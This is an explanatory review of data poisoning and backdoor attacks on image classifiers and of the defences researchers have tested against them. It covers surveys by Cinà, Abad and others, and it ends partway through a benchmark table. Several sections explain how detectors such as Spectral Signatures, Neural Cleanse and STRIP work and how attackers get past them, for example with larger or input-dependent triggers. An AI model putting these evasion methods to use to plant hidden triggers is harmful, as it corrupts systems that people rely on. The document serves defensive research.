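# Which data poisoning attacks have attracted defences and which remain largely unaddressed

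## What is data poisoning, and how are attacks and defences classified?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or changes training examples so that the resulting machine learning model misbehaves in a way that suits the attacker. This is possible because most developers get at least some of their data from elsewhere, by scraping the web, buying it or collecting it from users. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) observes that dataset builders often accept data from the kind of outsiders that ordinary computer security tries to keep out with tools such as firewalls.

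The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists a few real cases in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, in less than a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mistrain Gmail's spam filter. Somebody also submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service for sharing malware samples, which caused that family to be misclassified. All three systems kept learning from new input after release. NIST adds that poisoning is hard to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training.

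Poisoning interferes with a model's training, whereas evasion alters the input to a model that has already been trained. In an evasion attack described by NIST, researchers fooled a road sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on signs. They had to find a sticker pattern that exploited a weakness the classifier already had. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) created the weakness during training, so they could use almost any sticker, including a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. They expected this kind of weakness to remain even if evasion were solved, because part of a neural network's purpose is to recognise a particular property of an input and act on it.

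An attacker can also tamper with a model's parameters directly. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classes this as a model attack, separate from data poisoning. The distinction is unclear only when the attacker runs the whole training process and can do both.

### What the attacker wants

Suppose a company trains a classifier to tell stop signs from speed-limit signs using 10,000 photographs, and an attacker controls 100 of them, or one per cent. The numbers are invented, but the two signs come from a diagram in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* classifies attacks first by goal, and NIST drew on its classification for its own.

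In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker tries to make the classifier less accurate in general. The 100 poisons shift the boundary between the two classes, so the classifier begins to label ordinary photographs of stop signs as speed limits. Security researchers call this a violation of availability, because the system becomes useless to its users. Poisoning one per cent of the training set may well be too little for such an attack. NIST notes that simple mislabelling can require a large percentage of poisoned samples, and the attacks on deep neural networks that keep every label correct assume that the attacker can alter nearly the whole training set. Cinà and colleagues left it open whether anyone could seriously degrade a deep network this way in practice.

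A targeted attack is much narrower. For example, an attacker might make the model read one photograph of a stop sign as a speed limit, while leaving the rest of its behaviour unchanged. Targeting a single, unaltered image makes the attack hard to notice, but also somewhat fragile. Cinà and colleagues complain that researchers often craft the poisons against a particular test image and then measure success on that same image. The attack may not work on another photograph of the same sign taken in different light.

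In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the model to respond to a secret signal, called the trigger. The 100 photographs show stop signs with a yellow square stuck on, labelled "speed limit", so the model learns to connect the square with that label. It then classifies stop signs with the square as speed limits but still recognises ordinary stop signs. Gu and colleagues carried out this attack using a set of 8,612 images of US traffic signs. Their network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed limits. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without poisoned data. They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

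Those percentages illustrate the field's two standard measures. The attack success rate is the share of triggered or targeted inputs on which the attacker gets the intended output. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on unaltered test inputs, which an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to keep high.

A backdoor can need far less poison than the one per cent in the example. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, added around 50 poisons to some 600,000 face images, about one in 12,000, and reached a success rate above 90%. They assumed an attacker who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data. However, the attacker must also alter the test data, in the example by putting the trigger on the sign. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training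 and test data.

### How the attacker makes a poison

The simplest method is label flipping: the attacker marks 100 stop signs as speed limits and leaves the pixels alone.

Bilevel optimisation is the most demanding method. The attacker simulates the company's training, works out how a small change to each poison would alter the finished model, adjusts the poisons and repeats. The name refers to one optimisation (the company fitting its model) nested inside another (the attacker improving the poisons). The computing time for an exact solution grows with the cube of the number of model parameters, so attacks on large networks rely on approximations.

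A neural network turns each image into a list of internal numbers, its features, before it chooses a class. In a feature collision attack, the attacker edits a photograph of a speed-limit sign very slightly until its features nearly match those of the target stop sign. A person still sees a speed-limit sign, but the model learns to classify images with similar features as speed limits, including the target. The attack depends on the layers that produce the features staying fixed, and Cinà and colleagues report that it fails completely once the victim retrains them.

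Backdoor triggers come in three sorts:

- A patch trigger is a small fixed pattern on part of the image, like the yellow square.
- A functional trigger is a change spread over the whole image, such as a faint wave pattern, a slight warp or a second picture blended in.
- A semantic trigger is something natural and meaningful. Chen and colleagues used a pair of ordinary reading glasses on a face. On a street sign it might be graffiti.

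An attack can combine a trigger with bilevel optimisation or feature collision, because the trigger appears on the test input, whereas the other two are ways to compute the training images. In the Hidden Trigger attack, for instance, the attacker uses feature collision to disguise patched images as natural ones. The training set then contains no visible patch, and the attacker reveals the patch only at test time, to activate the backdoor.

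Attacks also differ in whether the attacker controls the labels. The yellow-square attack above is dirty-label because the attacker labels a photograph of a stop sign "speed limit", which a careful human checker would catch. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example has the label a human would give it. NIST considers this the more realistic assumption and gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file but the labels come from antivirus signatures or other outside methods. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples to work. Zhao and colleagues make this distinction one of the main axes of their taxonomy, with separate classes for attacks that change labels, inputs or both.

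### Who does the training

The attacker's options also depend on how the company gets its model. If the company trains from scratch, it starts from random parameters and uses all 10,000 photographs, so the attacker has to tamper with the photographs. If it fine-tunes, it downloads a network that somebody else has trained and adapts the last part to street signs, so the attacker can tamper with either the photographs or the downloaded network. Gu and colleagues tested an attack through the downloaded network by retraining the final layers of their backdoored US network on clean Swedish signs. The backdoor survived in weakened form. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, while a network adapted from a clean one scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

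In outsourced training, an outside firm does all the training and the company never sees which data it used. A malicious firm can poison the data, change the training settings or write the parameters by hand. The company's only safeguard is to test the delivered model on photographs it kept back. It would reject a model with poor accuracy, so this test stops the usual indiscriminate attack. The test doesn't catch a backdoor, because the company's photographs contain no yellow squares to trigger it.

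### Six families of defence

Cinà and colleagues sort more than 70 defences for image classifiers into six families. The table lists what each family requires of the defender and which attacks it cannot work against, even in principle.

| Defence family | When it acts | What the defender must hold | Impossible against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data sanitisation | Before training | The training data; for a few methods, some clean data too | – |
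| Robust training | During training | The training data, control of training and the model's weights | – |
| Model inspection | Before deployment | The finished model; the rest varies, and some methods need clean data or the training data | – |
| Model sanitisation | Before deployment | Weights it can change, usually with some clean data | – |
| Trigger reconstruction | Before deployment | The model and some inputs to try on it; for some methods the model's outputs are enough | Indiscriminate and targeted attacks |
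| Test data sanitisation | While the model is in use | The incoming inputs and the model's outputs; some methods need more | Indiscriminate attacks |

Training data sanitisation means finding and removing poisoned examples, such as the 100 bad photographs. The argument for it is that a poison must differ from the other data to affect the model. Some methods look for outliers in the images and labels themselves, and others in the features a network computes from them. However, a poison need not differ in the respect that the defender measures. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) judges most training-time defences largely ineffective against clean-label and stealthy backdoor attacks because the poisons look statistically normal. This judgement comes from a survey of earlier papers, not a new experiment.

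Robust training leaves the poisons in the data and limits their effect. Suppose the company splits its photographs into 250 groups of 40, trains a small model on each group and takes a majority vote of their predictions. The attacker's 100 images can reach at most 100 groups, so at least 150 models train on no poisoned images. The drawback is that a model trained on only 40 photographs will not be very good. Other robust training methods add noise or blend images during training, or cap the influence of any single example. All of these methods assume that the company does its own training, so a company that outsources training cannot use them.

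Model inspection checks whether someone has tampered with a network. One approach trains a second classifier to distinguish clean networks from backdoored ones, using the outputs of many of each. NIST warns that this can mean training thousands of networks to check one.

If a model is found to be poisoned, the defender can try to repair it through model sanitisation, either by removing suspicious neurons or by retraining the network on clean data until it loses the association learned from the poisoned data. A company that rents the model and can only send it queries cannot use either method.

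Trigger reconstruction tries to recover the trigger, in this case the yellow square, from the model itself. Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that makes the model assign a whole batch of photographs to one class. If a very small pattern is enough, it probably resembles the trigger. NIST points out that such methods generally assume a fixed pattern, which suits patches much better than functional or semantic triggers.

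Test data sanitisation is the only family of defences that operates after deployment, and the only kind of sanitisation available to a company that rents its model. Some methods find the suspicious part of a photograph and mask it. Others overlay more pictures on the photograph and check whether the output changes. An ordinary stop sign soon becomes unrecognisable under the overlays, but a sign with a trigger can keep being classified as "speed limit", and this consistency reveals the trigger.

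Other surveys classify defences differently. Goldblum and colleagues separate defences that detect poisoning from those that produce a sound model despite it, while *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) groups them by the stage at which they are applied. The six-way division is more useful for comparing protection across attacks because it most closely matches what a defender in a given position can do.

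### Pairings that logic rules out

Cinà and colleagues pair twelve kinds of attack with the six families of defence and mark nine of the 72 pairings as impossible. Six of the nine pair trigger reconstruction with indiscriminate or targeted attacks, which use no trigger. The other three pair test data sanitisation with indiscriminate attacks. Cleaning the photographs that the poisoned model gets wrong would change nothing, because they are ordinary photographs and the fault is in the model. The company can detect this sort of damage more simply since, as NIST notes, it usually shows up in standard accuracy figures.

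Targeted attacks also leave the target photograph unaltered, so a defence that masks or removes part of the input has nothing to remove. Cinà and colleagues nevertheless mark this pairing of attack and defence as untested rather than impossible, because a targeted attack makes the model behave implausibly on inputs close to the target. For example, the model may read one photograph of a stop sign as a speed limit but read a nearly identical photograph correctly. A defence that compares the answers of several models, or the answers to several noisy copies of one photograph, might detect this inconsistency.

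The other blanks in their table mean only that they found no published test. For example, they found no tests of model inspection or model sanitisation against indiscriminate attacks, although a company could in principle retrain a damaged classifier on clean photographs. A count of missing defences should include these blanks but not the nine impossible pairings.

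## How many defences has each type of attack attracted?

Cinà and colleagues used a grid to pair attacks with defences. Each cell lists the papers whose authors tested a defence from one family against one type of attack. For example, if a team ran Neural Cleanse on a network with the yellow-square backdoor, its paper would go in the row for patch triggers and the column for trigger reconstruction. The cell records only that somebody ran the test, so a defence that did badly could still appear there.

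The table below gives the number of papers in each cell. A dash means that Cinà and colleagues found no test, and a cross means that the pairing is impossible. Some papers appear in several cells of the same row, so the last column counts each paper once.

| Attack | Training data sanitisation | Robust training | Model inspection | Model sanitisation | Trigger reconstruction | Test data sanitisation | Different papers |
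|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Indiscriminate** | | | | | | | |
| Label flipping | 3 | 7 | – | – | × | × | 10 |
| Bilevel, dirty-label | 2 | 4 | – | – | × | × | 6 |
| Bilevel, clean-label | – | – | – | – | × | × | 0 |
| **Targeted** | | | | | | | |
| Bilevel, dirty-label | 1 | – | – | – | × | – | 1 |
| Feature collision, clean-label | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | × | – | 9 |
| Bilevel, clean-label | 2 | 3 | – | – | × | – | 5 |
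| **Backdoor** | | | | | | | |
| Patch trigger | 6 | 9 | 13 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 49 |
| Semantic trigger | – | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Functional trigger | 2 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 20 |
| Feature collision with a patch, clean-label | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Bilevel with a functional trigger | – | – | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Bilevel with a patch, clean-label | – | 1 | – | – | – | – | 1 |

The grid contains 71 different papers, and 49 of them tested a defence on a patch trigger. Researchers had tried 39 of the 63 possible pairings at least once, and 20 of the 24 blanks are in the six bilevel rows. Bilevel attacks are thinly covered whether the goal is indiscriminate, targeted or a backdoor, so the gaps have more to do with how the attacker makes the poison than with the attacker's goal.

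The columns also matter, because a defender can only use defences that work with what it has access to. All the tests on indiscriminate attacks, and most of those on targeted attacks, involved training data sanitisation or robust training, both of which require the training data. If the street-sign company downloads a finished network without its training data, it can choose from dozens of methods tested on backdoors, but Cinà and colleagues found only two papers that tested model inspection or model sanitisation on a targeted attack.

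### What the headline counts refer to

Cinà and colleagues count around fifty defences against patch triggers, eleven against semantic triggers, one each against bilevel targeted attacks and bilevel patch backdoors, and none against indiscriminate clean-label bilevel attacks.

The single defence against "bilevel targeted attacks" is in the dirty-label row and doesn't cover the clean-label version. It comes from a 2018 paper by Frederickson and colleagues that also appears in the survey's list of attacks. The clean-label row lists five more papers on bilevel targeted attacks, and NIST considers this version more realistic. All five tested training data sanitisation or robust training, so they don't help the company with the downloaded network.

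The other problem is that the unit of counting seems to change between the two figures. "Around fifty" matches the number of different papers in the patch row, 49, but "eleven" matches the number of entries in the semantic row, where two of the nine papers appear twice. One of the two, from 2017, proposes separate methods for repairing a model and for screening its inputs, so counting it twice is reasonable. The other describes a single method, AEVA, which Cinà and colleagues list under both model inspection and trigger reconstruction.

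Counting entries in both rows gives 59 against 11, and counting papers gives 49 against 9. Both ratios are about 5.4 to 1, slightly higher than the ratio of the headline numbers.

One of the nine papers in the semantic row, Shan and colleagues (2022), arguably shouldn't count. Cinà and colleagues note that its method is a forensic tool for identifying poisoned training examples after an attack, and was never meant as a defence. Without it, the semantic row has eight papers, the patch row 48 and the clean-label bilevel targeted row four. The table lists it under training data sanitisation in three rows and under robust training in a fourth, so the column totals are rougher than the row totals.

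The number of defences isn't proportional to the number of published attacks either. Cinà and colleagues list four attacks with patch triggers, seven with functional triggers and three with semantic triggers. That works out at about twelve defence papers for each patch attack and about three for each functional or semantic attack, so semantic triggers had received no less attention per attack than functional ones.

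An attack type may have few defences partly because it has few attacks. There was only one defence paper on bilevel patch backdoors, but the survey also included only one such attack. For indiscriminate bilevel attacks, the dirty-label version had nine attacks and six defence papers, while the clean-label version had three attacks and no defences. Comparing counts is crude, since some attacks are far more important than others, but it suggests that the clean-label version is a real gap and not just a shortage of attacks to defend against.

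### Tests on more than one type of trigger

A defence that works on the yellow square might do nothing against a faint wave pattern spread over the whole sign. Cinà and colleagues complain that only about one sixth of defences had been tested against different kinds of trigger.

The figure is higher in their grid, where the rows for patch, functional and semantic triggers contain 52 different papers, 22 of which (42%) appear in at least two of the rows. In the same passage, Cinà and colleagues say that only one test data sanitisation defence was tested on more than one trigger type, but the grid shows three. One of the two extra defences is STRIP, the picture-overlay method, which appears under both patch and functional triggers. It isn't clear why the grid and the text differ, but the one-sixth figure may rest on a stricter rule that they don't state.

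The complaint holds even with the more generous figure, because most of these defences were tested against only one type of trigger, nearly always a patch. Thirty of the 52 papers appear in only one of the three rows, 27 of them in the patch row, and only four appear in all three.

### Backdoor defence papers up to 2025

The newest papers in the grid date from 2022, and the field has grown a great deal since. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) covers 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. (The title is short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of critical review in computer security.) Nine leading conferences on security and AI supplied 181 of the papers, and two older ones were added because later researchers so often use them for comparison. Of the 181, 135 (about three quarters) appeared in 2023 or later and are therefore too recent for the grid.

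Abad and colleagues ranked individual attacks by how often researchers had tested defences on them, whereas Cinà and colleagues counted the defences for each family of attack. Abad and colleagues also covered only backdoors, so their figures can't show whether anyone has since filled the empty row for indiscriminate attacks. The 2025 survey by Zhao and colleagues can't show this either, because it leaves out defences to concentrate on attacks.

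The ranking does show that researchers have been slow to change which attacks they test on. The two most common both date from 2017: BadNets, the yellow-square attack of Gu and colleagues, and Blended, in which Chen and colleagues mixed a second picture into the image. The most recent of the top five was SIG, which uses a faint wave signal. Abad and colleagues date it to 2021, although Cinà and colleagues cite a 2019 paper for it. If researchers kept testing on the same few attacks, many of the newer papers would fall into the patch and functional rows, which were already the fullest.

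Abad and colleagues also report that researchers rarely tested clean-label attacks, but they give no percentage. This is slightly at odds with their own ranking, since SIG was originally a clean-label attack. Most triggers in the tests were visible. Abad and colleagues mention only one case of a dynamically generated trigger, meaning one that changes with the input.

Their other figures describe how thoroughly researchers tested each defence:

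- About 58% of the defences had faced an adaptive attacker, with a higher share at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). The introduction says that such tests almost never happen, which their own count contradicts.
- Only 9 of the 183 papers reported any measure of how stealthy the attack was.
- Most papers tested a defence on between one and five attacks, and on one to three types of model.
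- Over 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of very small images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures in ten classes. About 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million images in 1,000 classes.

In their introduction, Abad and colleagues describe the 73% as the share of defences tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but in their conclusion they describe it as the share tested only on those datasets. The first version is safer, because they also found that most defences were tested on three datasets, which must include at least one other.

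The 58% means only that the researchers considered an attacker who knew about the defence. The defence's own inventors usually design that attack, and they have little reason to make it as strong as possible. Abad and colleagues agree that testing against an adaptive attacker is crucial but not enough to show that a defence works.

The number of defences has also grown unevenly across the stages of a model's life. Nearly 60% act on a model after training, 33% act during training, and few act before it. Abad and colleagues regard this as a weakness, because a defender who waits until training is over has already let the attack succeed. They recommend more work on the earlier stages. But a company that downloads a trained model can only use defences that act after training, so having many of them isn't necessarily a mistake.

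### What a count leaves out

The counts don't measure whether the defences work. Cinà and colleagues list three adaptive attacks on backdoor defences, which together broke six of the defences in the patch row. All three broke Neural Cleanse. The six papers belong in the 49 as a record of what researchers tested, but they should not count towards a measure of protection. The other 43 defences aren't necessarily safer. Cinà and colleagues point out that adaptive attacks tended to break the same defences, so quite possibly nobody had seriously tried to break most of the others.

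A defence can stop an attack but also damage the model's normal performance. For example, it might remove the backdoor from the street-sign company's classifier but leave it unable to recognise ordinary signs. Some defences did roughly this when Abad and colleagues ran them on a larger dataset. Many papers don't report enough for a reader to check for this damage. Only about 48% of the papers at AI conferences and 39% of those at security conferences reported clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, while 65% and 80% reported attack success rate. Only about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run.

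The papers in one row are also not independent of each other. Cinà and colleagues describe seven later papers as improvements to Neural Cleanse. Some make it faster when there are many classes, some detect triggers more accurately, and others work without access to the model's gradients (which show how a small change in the input would alter the output). Six of the seven are in the patch row with Neural Cleanse. All seven rely on the assumption that a compact pattern can push many inputs into one class. An attacker who finds a way around that assumption may defeat several of the defences at once, so the count of 49 papers overstates the number of separate defences.

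An empty cell can understate the protection available, because a defence designed for one attack may well work on another that nobody tried. Cinà and colleagues suggest that model sanitisation, which researchers had tested mainly on backdoors, might also work against targeted attacks. The zero for indiscriminate clean-label bilevel attacks is good evidence of neglect, but it doesn't prove that existing defences would fail against them.

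Nearly all of these figures come from image classification. Cinà and colleagues built the grid around it. They also cite work on spam filters, malware detection, audio, language and reinforcement learning, but don't sort that work by attack and defence. Images also dominate the papers that Abad and colleagues collected, although text has received more attention since 2022. Of the 160 defences that they sorted by type of data, 140 handle only one type.

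Even within computer vision, the counts may not apply to every task. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* warns that defences for classifying whole images don't automatically work for models that locate objects or label every pixel. An attacker can make such a model fail to detect a stop sign while it handles the rest of the street correctly. A defence that looks for inputs pushed into the wrong class could easily miss this, because the model hasn't put the sign in any class.

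## Why do patch-trigger backdoors have so many defences, and do they work?

The yellow square is easy for an attacker to use because it is small, always looks the same and works on almost any photograph, but those properties also make it easier to find. The poisoned photographs also carry the wrong label, so the network can only fit them by giving the square more weight than the sign itself. Researchers developed a separate line of defence from measuring each of these regularities. This explains much of why there are 49 papers on patch triggers, although many of those defences fail once the attacker removes the regularity they measure or the dataset gets larger.

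### Outliers in the network's features

One of the earliest defences exploits the mislabelling. After the attack, the street-sign company's "speed limit" class contains many speed-limit signs and a few stop signs with a yellow square. The network needs the square to put those stop signs in the class, so their features should contain a strong signal that the other images lack. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for that signal as follows:

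1. Train a network on all the data, poisons included.
2. For each class, collect the features of every image from a late layer and subtract the class average.
3. Find the direction in which the features vary most (the top singular vector).
4. Score each image by the square of its component in that direction.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores and train a new network from scratch on the rest.

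The number of images to remove from each class is 1.5 times the largest number of poisons that the defender expects.

This works if the poisons are far enough from the clean images for the direction of greatest variation to run between the two groups. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of poisons in the class (below one half), $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ the average features of the clean and poisoned images, and $\sigma^2$ a limit on the variance of either group in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the groups almost completely if

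$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

If poisons make up 5% of the class, the averages have to be about 11 standard deviations apart. At 1%, they have to be about 24 apart. The method may work with smaller gaps, since Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constant, but the formula shows why a smaller share of poison is harder to detect.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class. The triggers were single pixels, small crosses and L shapes. In nine of the 16 runs in their main results, the method removed every poison, and in the worst run it missed 57 out of 250. The attack succeeded 74% to 99.9% of the time before the removal and at most 8.3% of the time after retraining. Most of that 8.3% was ordinary error, because a network trained on clean data made the same mistake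 on 8.0% of the images. Clean accuracy stayed at 92–93%. Merging cats and dogs into one class, which makes the clean images more varied, didn't hide the poisons.

The defence discards a lot of clean data. If 250 poisoned images are expected, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, and at least 3,500 of those 3,750 images are clean. It also needs the network's features, because Tran and colleagues found the signal too weak to detect in the raw pixels.

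Activation Clustering uses a similar idea. According to *3S-Attack* (Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2025), the defender clusters the neuron activations of each class and suspects a class that splits unusually cleanly.

Both methods depend on a difference between poisoned and clean images that the attacker may be able to remove. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) used poisons with correct labels and features close to those of the clean images. It tested Spectral Signatures on 800 images, 100 of which were poisoned. The defence was given the class that contained the poisons and could flag 135 images, but it found none of the poisons for most of the class pairs tested and about half for one pair.

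### A trigger small enough to reconstruct

Neural Cleanse, the trigger reconstruction method that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, needs no poisoned data. It relies on the yellow square being a shortcut, meaning that a backdoored network will classify an arbitrary photograph as a speed-limit sign after a much smaller change than a clean network would need.

For each label $t$, the defender looks for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which determines how much of the pattern to paste over each pixel. The search minimises

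$$\text{loss}\big(f((1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta),\ t\big) + \lambda \|m\|_1$$

over a batch of clean images $x$. The first term pushes the network $f$ to assign all the images to label $t$. The second term penalises large masks, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty.

The defender then compares the sizes of the masks. If the network has ten labels and their masks have sizes 20, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120, the median size is 97.5. The median distance from that value, known as the median absolute deviation, is 12.5. Multiplying this by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data, which gives about 18.5. The mask of 20 is 77.5 below the median, so its label scores 77.5 / 18.5, or about 4.2. This is well above the usual cut-off of 2, so the defender concludes that the label has a backdoor. The mask of 120 scores only 1.2, and would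 not be suspicious even with a higher score, because only unusually small masks suggest a trigger.

An attacker can avoid detection by using a larger trigger. If the trigger in this example needs a mask of 70 instead of 20, the median and the median absolute deviation stay the same, but the score falls to about 1.5, below the cut-off. With these numbers, any trigger that needs a mask larger than about 60 escapes detection.

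An attacker can also plant separate triggers for several labels. Suppose four of the ten labels are infected and have masks of 20, while the other six have masks of 95 to 120. Each infected label still scores about 2.6. With a fifth infected label, half the masks are small, the median falls to 60, and the score drops to about 0.7, so the defender sees nothing unusual.

Both weaknesses appear in practice. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) cite reports that large triggers evade Neural Cleanse. They also infer from Neural Cleanse's published results on a face dataset that it stops working when distinct triggers infect more than 36.9% of the labels.

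### Predictions that survive a second picture

The trigger also dominates everything else in the image, and STRIP, the picture-overlay defence, measures how strongly. For every incoming image, the defender makes $N$ copies, blends each with a different clean image and calculates

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i},$$

where $y_{n,i}$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $i$ for blend $n$. This quantity, the average entropy, measures the network's uncertainty. It is 0 if the network is certain about every blend, and about 3.3 if it always considers ten classes equally likely. An image with a low value probably contains a trigger.

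Gao and colleagues explain the method in terms of how much the predicted class varies from blend to blend, but the formula measures how unsure the network is about each blend. A network that confidently classified four blends as 5, 3, 0 and 7 would score 0, the same as if it had confidently classified them all as 7. The method therefore relies on blends of clean images leaving the network unsure, which they evidently did in the experiments.

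The defender has no triggered images for setting the threshold, so Gao and colleagues fit a normal distribution to the entropies of clean images and set the threshold to reject, say, 1% of them. On MNIST, with a small square as the trigger, this setting missed 1.85% of the triggered digits. (They claim a miss rate below 1% in all the case studies, which is inconsistent with their table.) On CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, STRIP missed none of the 2,000 triggered images in each test. Ten blends were enough for the traffic signs and took about 6 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction.

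Unlike Neural Cleanse, STRIP doesn't need the trigger to be small. Gao and colleagues blended a faint Hello Kitty picture over entire images and could still separate the triggered images from the clean ones. But the margin was very thin, with the lowest entropy of a clean image at 0.0035 and the highest of a triggered image at 0.0024. A defender who had never seen a triggered image would not know to put the threshold between these values.

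### Fast learning and separate neurons

A network learns to recognise the same yellow square in every poisoned image faster than it learns to recognise stop signs in different weather and light. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2021, exploits this difference during training. In the first few passes through the data, the network's error falls much faster on the poisons than on most clean images. The defender sets aside the small share of examples with the lowest error and later trains the network to increase its error on them, so as to break the link between the square and the label. The defender doesn't have to find every poison, because a good sample can be enough. But some clean images are also easy to learn, and a backdoor that the network learns slowly would not stand out.

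Other defences try to repair a network that has already been trained. Fine-Pruning (2018) assumes that the backdoor relies on neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs. The defender runs clean photographs through the network, removes the least active neurons and retrains the rest on clean data. The retraining matters because an attacker can make the backdoor use the same neurons as ordinary signs, and pruning alone would leave those neurons in place.

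Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) retrains the network without removing neurons. The defender first retrains a copy of the network, the "teacher", on a small clean dataset. The defender then trains the original to match the teacher's attention, meaning the parts of the image its internal layers respond to most strongly. If the original responds to the yellow square and the teacher doesn't, this training reduces the difference. Neither Fine-Pruning nor NAD requires the defender to know what the trigger looks like, so both could in principle work on triggers other than patches.

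### Triggers without a fixed pattern

Functional triggers lack some of the features these defences measure. WaNet, which Nguyen and Tran published in 2021, warps the whole image very slightly instead of pasting a patch onto it. A mask and a pattern therefore describe the trigger poorly, and Neural Cleanse is unlikely to reconstruct it.

A year earlier, Nguyen and Tran had gone further with input-aware triggers. They trained a second network, the generator, to make a different trigger for every image, so that a trigger made for one image doesn't work on another. This leaves no universal pattern for Neural Cleanse to find. Blending in a second picture can also disturb the match between image and trigger, which makes the network's prediction less stable and STRIP less effective. LIRA, an attack by Doan and colleagues (2021), trains the generator together with the classifier to make the trigger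 both effective and almost invisible. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* concludes that many classical methods work on reusable patches but struggle with triggers that depend on the input.

These attacks still leave some regularities. Abad and colleagues describe WaNet as stealthy in the input but not in the network's features, so a method such as Spectral Signatures might still detect what Neural Cleanse misses. They describe another attack, Grond, as stealthy in the input, the features and the model's parameters.

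The WaNet, input-aware trigger and LIRA papers also assume an attacker who controls the training. That is realistic if the street-sign company outsources training or downloads a finished network, but an attacker who can only contribute photographs has less freedom to shape the backdoor.

### Attacks designed around a particular defence

An attacker can also keep the yellow square but make it work only on images from some classes. Gao and colleagues poisoned seven of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 so that the network would classify their images as horses when the trigger was present. The trigger succeeded on 98.2% of images from those seven classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Gao and colleagues conclude that STRIP, Neural Cleanse and a related defence called SentiNet all appear ineffective against such a backdoor, because each assumes that the trigger works on any image.

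This restriction barely hinders an attacker who cares about only one class. The stop-sign attack is already close to this design, since all the poisoned images show stop signs and the attacker doesn't need the square to work on anything else.

STRIP is also vulnerable to an attacker who controls training. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) retrained a network until clean and triggered images had almost the same entropy when blended with other images, while the attack success rate stayed at 95%.

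Qi and colleagues (2023) showed that poisoned data alone, without any access to the training process, can hide a backdoor from defences based on features. Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering rely on "latent separability", the assumption that poisons and clean images form separate groups inside the network. To break this assumption in the street-sign example, the attacker adds some photographs of signs with the yellow square and the correct label alongside the mislabelled ones. The square alone then no longer reliably indicates "speed limit", so the network learns a more complicated rule and is less likely to place the poisons in a group of their own. The attacker also puts weaker or varied versions of the trigger in the training data and saves the full version for the attack.

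The attack may still fail against other kinds of defence. Abad and colleagues classify one of its versions, Adap-Blend, as stealthy in the features but not in the input.

### Sixteen defences under the same conditions

Most of the results above come from the defences' own inventors, who chose the datasets and attacks. Abad and colleagues tested 16 defences under common conditions, according to their abstract and list, although their introduction gives the number as 15. Their main comparison covers 13, and a separate detection test covers the other three (Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN).

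The experiments covered three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small colour pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K. Abad and colleagues trained three convolutional networks and one vision transformer, a newer design that divides the image into patches and relates them to each other. They used five attacks:

- BadNets, with a fixed patch
- Blended, with a second picture mixed into the image
- WaNet, with a slight warp
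- AdvDoor, with a faint pattern computed to mislead the network on any image
- Narcissus, a clean-label attack

The experiments tested the defences on training data that was 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 20% poisoned. Narcissus was limited to lower rates because it can only poison images from the target class. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time.

The table shows results for eight of the defences at a poisoning rate of 1%, averaged over the attacks and networks. Without an attack or a defence, the networks averaged about 80% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet-1K.

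| Defence | Method | CIFAR-100: attack success | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K: attack success | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDB | Plants a protective backdoor to override the attacker's | 36.7% | 64.8% | Did not finish | Did not finish |
| NAD | Copies the attention of a cleaned network | 33.2% | 64.5% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| Trap and Replace | Traps the backdoor in one part of the network and replaces that part | 18.1% | 55.2% | 2.9% | 14.6% |
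| I-BAU | Trains the network to ignore trigger-like changes | 24.6% | 40.2% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
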